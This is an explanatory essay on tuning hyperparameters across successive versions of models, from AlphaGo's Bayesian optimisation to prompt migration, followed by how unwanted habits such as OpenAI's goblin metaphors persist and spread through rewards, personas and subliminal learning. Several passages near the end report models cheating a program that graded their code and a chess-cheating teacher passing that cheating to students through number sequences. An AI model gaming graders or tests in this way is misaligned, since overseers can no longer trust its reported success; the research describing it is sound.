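AI systems now make some of the changes themselves, often many in a row, and tuning affects how good those changes appear. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The researchers took versions from the middle of such runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 trials of Bayesian optimisation for each. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. Of the 15 tuned intermediate programs compared with the best program the system eventually found, 13 matched or beat it.

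On these mathematical problems, tuning an earlier version of the code could achieve almost everything that later rewriting did. A team that compares new code with old code has to tune both, or it may attribute to the code a gain that came from the hyperparameters. This is easier when searches take less compute.

*Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that builds tuning into this process. The language model must declare each tunable hyperparameter in the code it writes, with a default value and either a range or a list of choices. Another program reads these declarations from the source, builds the search space and tunes the new version with Optuna. Comparing two versions' declarations would show which hyperparameters had been added, removed or given a different range. If a fixed setting had become tunable, its default could supply the old value,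 which best-first had to guess for XGBoost.

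## Tuning over many development cycles: AlphaGo

Stoll and colleagues tested one code change and one old search at a time. A long project alternates between code changes and searches for months or years, as DeepMind did while developing AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

### What DeepMind tuned

AlphaGo chooses its moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations of the game. To judge a position, it combines a value network's estimate of who will win with *rollouts*, in which a fast, weaker player finishes the game. According to *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the team already had reliable ways to tune the networks' training, so it concentrated on the settings used during play. These included how widely the search explores, how AlphaGo divides its thinking time, and the *mixing ratio* between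 rollouts and the value network. The team tuned 3 to 10 settings at once.

To test a configuration, the team played it against a fixed baseline. At first the team varied one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for each value, which took about 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process needed only 50 games per configuration. A win rate from 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 games. The Gaussian process was given an estimate of this noise and could also use results from similar configurations.

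Each search started at a win rate of 50% because the untuned version was playing a copy of itself. In two rounds before the Lee Sedol match, tuning raised the win rate to 63.2% and 64.4%, gains of 94 and 103 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The paper's summary also includes a rise to 66.5% before the match. In the detailed results, that figure comes from tuning how AlphaGo divided its thinking time, against an opponent that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move.

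After each round, the tuning team passed the best values to the developers of the next version, so the gains accumulated. If the two Elo gains added up, the tuned settings alone would give a win rate of about 76% against the untuned ones. The team also plotted how the win rate varied with each setting and with pairs of settings, and used the plots to choose what to tune in later versions. Stoll and colleagues' drop-unimportant strategy automates that choice, but it often failed in their tests. However, AlphaGo's searches could run to a few hundred trials, which give much better estimates of importance than 10 to 40 trials.

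AlphaGo Zero, a later version, also got its hyperparameters from Bayesian optimisation, and its successor AlphaZero reused them, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

### A sequence of searches

In the general problem, each version t has its own search space X_t, a result f_t(x) for each configuration x, and a budget of b_t trials. The search at each version produces a log D_t of the configurations tried and their results. The task at version t is to find the best x in X_t within b_t trials, using the logs D_1 to D_(t−1). Stoll and colleagues call this "continuous" transfer, relate it to continual learning and leave it for future work.

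AlphaGo's logs would be hard to combine directly. The baseline changed with every version, so a win rate of 60% in one round stood for a different playing strength from 60% in another. The order of the configurations within a round is easier to compare. A developer could use the old logs in three ways:

- *Use only the last search.* This is simple, and it suits gradual changes like those in Hellan and colleagues' tests.
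- *Pool all the trials in one statistical model.* The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials. With 49 old searches of 50 trials each, one pooled model needs roughly 2,400 times as much computation as 49 separate ones.
- *Weight each old search by how well it ranks the new results.* The new search runs a few trials first, and old searches that would have put those trials in the right order get more influence.

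Feurer, Letham and Bakshy (2018), in *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, developed a method of the third kind for Facebook, where developers retrain some models as often as daily. They also describe Google's variant of the first policy, which models each search as a correction to the predictions from the previous search.

### Weighting old searches by their rankings

Suppose a developer has run five trials on a new version and has models fitted to the logs of versions 2 and 6. Each model predicts the error of the same five configurations:

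| Configuration | Measured error on the new version | Predicted from version 2 | Predicted from version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| B | 6% | 13% | 23% |
| C | 7% | 10% | 22% |
| D | 8% | 11% | 25% |
| E | 9% | 14% | 27% |
| Misordered pairs | | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Version 2's predictions are closer to the measured errors, but they rank C and D ahead of A and B. Version 6's predictions are much too high, but their only ranking mistake is to swap B and C. A search depends on ranking the configurations correctly, so version 6 is the more useful guide.

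Five trials are weak evidence, though. A model that ordered the configurations at random would misorder four pairs or fewer 41% of the time, so version 2 has shown no sign of being useful. The random model would misorder one pair or fewer only 4% of the time. But if a developer checks 20 unrelated old versions, there is a 57% chance that at least one does as well as version 6 by luck.

An earlier method that Feurer and colleagues describe turns the share of misordered pairs, d, into a weight of 1 − (d/ρ)², and ignores any model for which d exceeds ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the two old versions get similar weights of 0.80 and 0.99, but with ρ = 0.1 both get zero. The developer has to choose ρ, and earlier experiments used both 0.9 and 0.1.

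Feurer and colleagues' own method has no such setting. It also takes account of how uncertain each model is:

1. Draw a set of plausible predictions from each old model and count the misordered pairs.
2. Do the same for a model of the new search, predicting each trial from the others so that it cannot simply repeat the measured results.
3. Record which model misordered the fewest pairs. A tie goes to the new search's model if it is among the best.
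4. Repeat many times. Each model's weight is the share of draws in which it came first.

If version 6 came first in 700 of 1,000 draws, the new search's model in 250 and version 2 in 50, the weights would be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. To make it less likely that an old model gains weight by luck, the method discards any old model that usually does much worse than the new search's model.

At Facebook, the researchers tuned eight image classifiers with the help of nine earlier searches. After 9 trials, the weighted method had found better settings than ordinary Bayesian optimisation found in 20. The old searches had less influence as new results came in, and by the twentieth trial the new search's own model had half the weight. However, the old searches came from different data sets, not from earlier versions of the same system.

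It is still unclear which weighting is best. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) found that ranking weights did best on three benchmarks and regression-based weights did best on six. Starting from old results generally helped, but it was less clear whether an extra safeguard against misleading searches did.

### Outdated evidence instead of forgetting

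A log of trials does not suffer from catastrophic forgetting, because developers can add new results without touching the old ones, and it takes up very little space. The main danger is that old results no longer apply. How much harm they do depends on how the best value of a setting moves between versions. The table shows three invented cases, with pooling simplified to averaging the old best values:

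| Best value in versions 1 to 4 | Best value in version 5 | Last search suggests | Pooling suggests | Ranking weights favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 (slow drift) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | Version 4 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 (jump) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No old version |
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.50, 0.10 (back and forth) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Versions 1 and 3 |

AlphaGo's settings behaved in all three ways:

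- *Drift.* Successive searches gave more and more weight to the value network and less to rollouts. The team eventually dropped rollouts altogether.
- *Jump.* When DeepMind moved AlphaGo to its TPU chips, the best values of existing settings changed and new settings appeared.
- *Back and forth.* The team also tuned fast players, which spent about 0.25 seconds per move and generated training games. Their best settings were very different from those of the normal player. Tuning four key versions of them gained 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo points.

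For tuning a new fast player, the log from the previous fast player would probably have been more useful than a more recent log from the normal player.

Ranking weights can detect a jump in the optimum only if the new trials contain evidence of it. If all five trials lie close to the old optimum, an old model may order them correctly and still miss a better region elsewhere. A search therefore needs some trials far from the old optimum, such as the third that transfer TPE picks at random.

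Developers can also lose knowledge by passing on only the chosen settings, because these don't show which other configurations failed or which settings have to change together. In AlphaGo, some settings were so closely linked that adjusting them one at a time, or even in pairs, could not reach the values that Bayesian optimisation found.

Catastrophic forgetting can return if a neural network stores what the tuner has learned. *Lifelong Bayesian Optimization* (Zhang, Jordon and colleagues, 2019) uses several small networks to predict how well configurations will perform, and trains them only on trials from the current search. A penalty keeps each network's weights close to their values from earlier searches, much like the uniform penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared with elastic weight consolidation. If the existing networks can't fit the new results, the method adds another network,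 which has no penalty.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on transplant records from 1985 to 2004, moving forward a few years at a time and tuning a model to predict three-year survival for each period. After 50 trials, their method found better settings than the alternatives on all three groups of patients. On smooth artificial functions, ordinary Gaussian processes needed fewer trials than their method.

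### Retuning at every model update

*Renate*, a software library from Amazon (Wistuba, Ferianc and colleagues, 2023), makes hyperparameter tuning part of each model update. Every update takes the new data, the current model and a saved state that includes the stored replay examples. The library can try many hyperparameter settings, keep the best resulting model and save the log, which some of its search methods use to speed up tuning in the next update.

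The researchers showed why one round of tuning may not be enough. They compared two replay methods on CIFAR-10, with the classes arriving in stages and 500 stored examples. The more elaborate method was clearly better with settings that earlier researchers had chosen by hand, but it had no advantage with the same settings when the classes arrived in a different order. Retuning at each update reduced the problem. A developer can't tune for the whole sequence in advance because the later data don't exist yet. This experiment did not measure how much time the old logs saved.

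### Settings that stay put

Developers can also redefine a setting so that its best value moves less. AlphaGo's team did this with the mixing ratio, r, which it wanted to vary with the move number, m:

r(m) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₀) + a × m)

Here r₀ is the ratio at the start of the game, a controls how fast it changes, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The best r₀ depended heavily on a, which had defeated attempts to tune them by hand. The good combinations all gave a ratio of about 0.48 at move 150, so the team replaced r₀ with r₁₅₀, the ratio at that move:

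r(m) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₁₅₀) + a × (m − 150))

A good curve needs r₀ = 0.30 when a = 0.005 and r₀ = 0.17 when a = 0.01. In the new formula, r₁₅₀ is 0.48 in both cases, so the developers could tune a and r₁₅₀ almost independently.

*μTransfer* applies a similar idea to a model's *width*, the number of units in each layer. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate usually falls as the width grows. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If a unit adds up 256 inputs of size 1 and all its weights move by 0.001 in the same direction, its sum changes by 0.256. With 2,048 inputs, the sum changes by 2.048, which may be too much. The *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, rescales the starting weights and the learning rates of different layers according to width. In this example, the developer would still enter 0.001, but μP would divide the wider layer's learning rate by eight,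 which brings the change back to 0.256.

A team can therefore tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that the original work moved settings from a model with 40 million weights to one with 6.7 billion, and that tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes a video model, reports that learning rates tuned at 30 million weights needed little adjustment at 1 billion.

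With this method, architecture, batch size and training length may still need separate tuning. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the formulas to several of these, but found that the best learning rate still changed when training ran for more steps. *Towards Guided Descent* lists weight decay among the settings that transfer, while *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the best weight decay halves when the width doubles.

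The usual explanation for μP may also be incomplete. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training a language model. After that, weight decay keeps the updates consistent across widths. Changing the weight decay between versions could therefore stop the learning rate from transferring too.

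### Prompts tuned for the previous model

A prompt is also a setting that developers choose by testing, and how well it works depends on the model. Companies that build on someone else's model have to revisit their prompts whenever the provider withdraws that model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products of this kind that has to do this roughly every 12 months. At Tursio, the company behind *Prompt Migration* (2025), the first move to a new model took a couple of months. Tests that identified the failing prompts cut the time to a couple of weeks.

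Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured what happens when developers keep their prompts unchanged. They used two fixed prompts to grade how well a text answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. The UMBRELA prompt asks for a grade directly, while the EXAM prompt first has the model check the text against a list of questions.

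| Exact agreement with human grades (%) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| EXAM | 39.0 | 45.1 |

The same upgrade made one prompt much worse and improved the other. Yu and colleagues report that UMBRELA lost 28.0% of the old model's correct grades. That figure must be a share of all grades, because agreement fell by more than 20 points, and losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered it by only about 16. The new model therefore got nearly half of the previously correct grades wrong. The minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash broke only 2.3%.

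Studies that move optimised prompts between different models also give mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers improved puzzle solving, 16 made it worse and two changed nothing. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4% across 11 models on a reasoning test. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts made from a model's own reasoning raised its scores by an average of 3.5 points, and prompts made from another model's reasoning raised them by 1.3.

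Old prompts are still a reasonable starting point, just as an old best configuration is for best-first. But editing a prompt, unlike adding to a log, can destroy knowledge. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that fixing errors one by one can quickly overwrite instructions that were working. Its method also uses successful answers when revising the prompt, to preserve the parts that produced them.

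### AI agents that read the logs

AI agents can now read past results and decide which lessons still apply, as AlphaGo's developers did by hand. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Meta and describe it in *Engram*. It stores each trial with the reason the agent gave for trying it. At the start of a session, it recommends lessons that fit the current model. Before each batch of trials, it retrieves similar past sessions and gives more weight to those that gained from the same changes as the current one. It also checks each proposed trial against past trials that changed the same settings.

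The researchers tested it on two advertising models. The agent's log for the first included 59 sessions with closely related models, while the log for the second contained only distant ones. They compared Engram with an agent that had no history and with one that had a plain journal of past sessions sorted by gain. The table shows the average reduction in error over five sessions:

| Reduction in error (%) | No history | Sorted journal | Engram |
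|---|---|---|---|
| First model, 16 trials | 3.75 | 6.01 | 6.43 |
| First model, 32 trials | 6.61 | 9.09 | 8.93 |
| Second model, 16 trials | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Second model, 32 trials | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.46 |

On both models, Engram needed 17 trials to match what the agent without history achieved in 32. The plain journal did as well as Engram when the log contained close relatives of the new model, but otherwise gave no significant advantage over having no history. Judging which evidence applies therefore mattered more when the old models were less similar to the new one.

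Two details support keeping complete logs. On the second model, the decisive change was a shorter learning-rate warm-up, which every Engram session found through a single past session out of 299. On the first model, the standard tuning guide recommended learning rates between 0.02 and 0.08 and warned against higher ones, but the best results needed at least 0.12. Guided by past results, every Engram session went that high. Of the five sessions without history, two never did and gained about 3%, while the other three gained about 9%.

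Agents can also get stuck when they haven't been given outdated advice. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 24 hours to tune 14 settings of a small language model, with every earlier trial in its prompt. The agent settled early on a narrow region of the search space and did worse than random search, while TPE did much better. The agent used a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, which is far weaker than the Claude Opus 5.5 behind Engram, so the result may not hold for current agents.

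The best method in that study combined the two approaches. A classical optimiser ran the search, and a language model received its internal state and could replace its proposal in 30% of trials. When the 27-billion-weight model handled 80% of the trials, the combination did worse than the classical optimiser alone.

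## A habit that persisted against its developers' wishes: OpenAI's goblins

Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI had never meant to teach this habit, but it spread through several versions in 2025 and 2026. Developers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a new version will lose something useful.

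OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the creatures to be included in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

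GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

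### How a reward for one personality could spread

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the Nerdy style, with a reward signal that scored how well an answer fit the style. To audit the signal, its coding agent, Codex, compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The signal tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

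A slight preference like this can have a large effect because each round of training starts with the habits left by the last one. If every round raised the odds of a creature metaphor by 10%, 30 rounds would raise them about 17-fold. Developers may then reuse the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the habit again even without a reward.

OpenAI measured some links in this chain and inferred others:

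| Link | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The reward taught the habit | The Nerdy signal favoured creature words in most datasets | That this preference caused the rise in goblins |
| The habit spread beyond Nerdy | During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | That the habit transferred from the Nerdy training |
| Model outputs passed it on | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" | That reused outputs reinforced the habit |

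The evidence for the second link is that mentions grew by a similar proportion with and without the prompt. For example, they might rise from 1% to 3% of answers with it and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would another part of training that encouraged mentions of creatures under every prompt. Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing this. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* presents the feedback loop as the established cause, but OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests transfer.

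### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Its fine-tuning data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

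As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that told GPT-5.5 never to talk about such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026). The instruction did not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removed it for users who wanted the goblins back.

Instructions can also override a trained habit only partly. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model until it accepted every harmful request in their test. When a system prompt told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

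### Goblins in a controlled experiment

Zhao and colleagues also tested how a goblin habit spreads. They generated answers to everyday requests that always mentioned a goblin, and fine-tuned small models on them under different system prompts. One of these prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under others. Training under a persona prompt had a much narrower effect, unless the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt:

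| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt (%) | Goblins under other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under a persona prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Without a system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Persona training raised the rate of goblins outside the persona by more than 20 percentage points in a model that already had the habit, but left it at 0.4% in a fresh model. This may help explain OpenAI's case, because ordinary ChatGPT answers already contained some goblins. However, the experiment used worked examples, all containing goblins, instead of rewards. It therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how much it contributed to the goblins in GPT-5.4.

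Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training under a prompt that evokes something close to this persona changes the persona too, so the trained behaviour spreads widely to other prompts. For 120 fine-tuned models, they measured how far the training prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state before fine-tuning. Greater distance correlated with narrower spread, at an average of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. A developer could therefore estimate before training which prompts carry the most risk of wide spread.

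Their remedy adds a penalty when the model's answers under the default prompt drift from those it gave before training. It measures the drift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Heirloom does when it copies an old model. With the penalty, the rate of goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts but stayed high, at 61.0%, under the training prompt. In a reinforcement-learning test where the model could cheat a program that graded its code, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy.

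The penalty protects whatever the model did before training began. If a team applied it to a model that already mentioned goblins by default, it would help preserve that habit.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins because the data contained the word. A word search would not find a trait passed on through *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks it up from a teacher's outputs that have no visible connection with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the effect in 2025. The owl experiment by Vo and colleagues, in which the trait faded over ten generations, is a variant of their experiment.

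van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the original procedure. It resembles one generation of that owl chain, except that the teacher gets its preference from a system prompt instead of from training. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered number sequences, and a control model trained on sequences from a teacher without the prompt. The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B, and it was stronger for politicians than for animals. A Qwen model trained on ordinary numbers named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and one trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.50. But the effect was uneven. Training on numbers from teachers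 that loved dogs, tigers or elephants made Qwen less likely to name those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

More complex behaviour can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control stayed at 26.6%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess environment, and students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token as well as the numbers it wrote.

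### How much a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same with letter counting. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

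*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the two models must share the internal structures that link a bias to small shifts in their outputs. Suppose one hidden unit in a model raises the scores of both "owl" and "417". A teacher prompted to love owls activates this unit more, so it writes "417" slightly more often. A student with the same starting weights can learn to write "417" more often by strengthening the same unit, which also makes "owl" more likely. In a separately pretrained model, the unit that raises the score of "417" may have no effect on "owl".

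In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separately examined the parts of the starting point that teacher and student share. They used small Pythia models with 160 million weights and counted a run as successful if its student favoured the target animal more than every control did.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs (%) | Median gain in successful runs (points) |
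|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Traits can therefore transfer between models that don't share a base, but the effect with number sequences is then small. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, sharing the teacher's base model gave no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. These probabilities include those of animal names, and removing the names from the loss reduced the transfer sharply. So developers who distil a new model from an old one with a different base can still pass on unwanted traits, even if the training text looks clean.

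Nief, Fu and colleagues are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The effect in their experiments depended on the size of the adapter, peaking at different sizes for different animals, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights, though in a far smaller model. Subliminal learning therefore seems to be a real but erratic risk. It is greatest where successive versions share a base model, as Composer 2 and 2.5 did, and one version's outputs help train the next.

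The goblins appeared openly in GPT-5.5's data, so OpenAI's account doesn't require a hidden channel. But if a similar habit passed from one model to another subliminally, a filter for creature words would miss it.

### Checking for habits that should have gone

Methods that preserve behaviour do not distinguish between behaviour the developers want and behaviour they don't. Elastic weight consolidation, adding weight differences and distillation can all carry a tic forward along with the skills. Discarding the old weights does not help if the new training data contain the old model's answers.

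The usual regression tests don't detect such habits either. An answer with a needless goblin can be correct in both versions, in which case it doesn't count as a negative flip. Comparing the two versions' vocabulary would reveal a growing habit, but not one that has stayed at the same level. To detect a steady habit, a developer needs to compare the model's writing with something else, for example the output of a version from before the habit began or human writing of the same kind.

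Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose two measures for each expression: the share of responses that contain it, and the share in which human judges find it unwarranted. If "frog" appears in 40 of 10,000 responses and "goblin" in 30, the first measure gives similar rates, 0.40% and 0.30%. If judges object to 2 of the frogs and 27 of the goblins, the second gives 0.02% and 0.27%, which identifies "goblin" as the tic. Detecting such rare habits requires large samples. A test of 1,000 responses will miss a habit that appears in one response in 1,000 about 37% of the time.

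Some developers already track particular unwanted traits. Anthropic scores its models for sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over about 4,000 automated investigations, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the models on sale in October 2026.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the sample size. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher model the habit of answering in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then passed the habit to student models through number sequences. The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none of the others, so testing them only on prompts without such names would not have revealed the habit.
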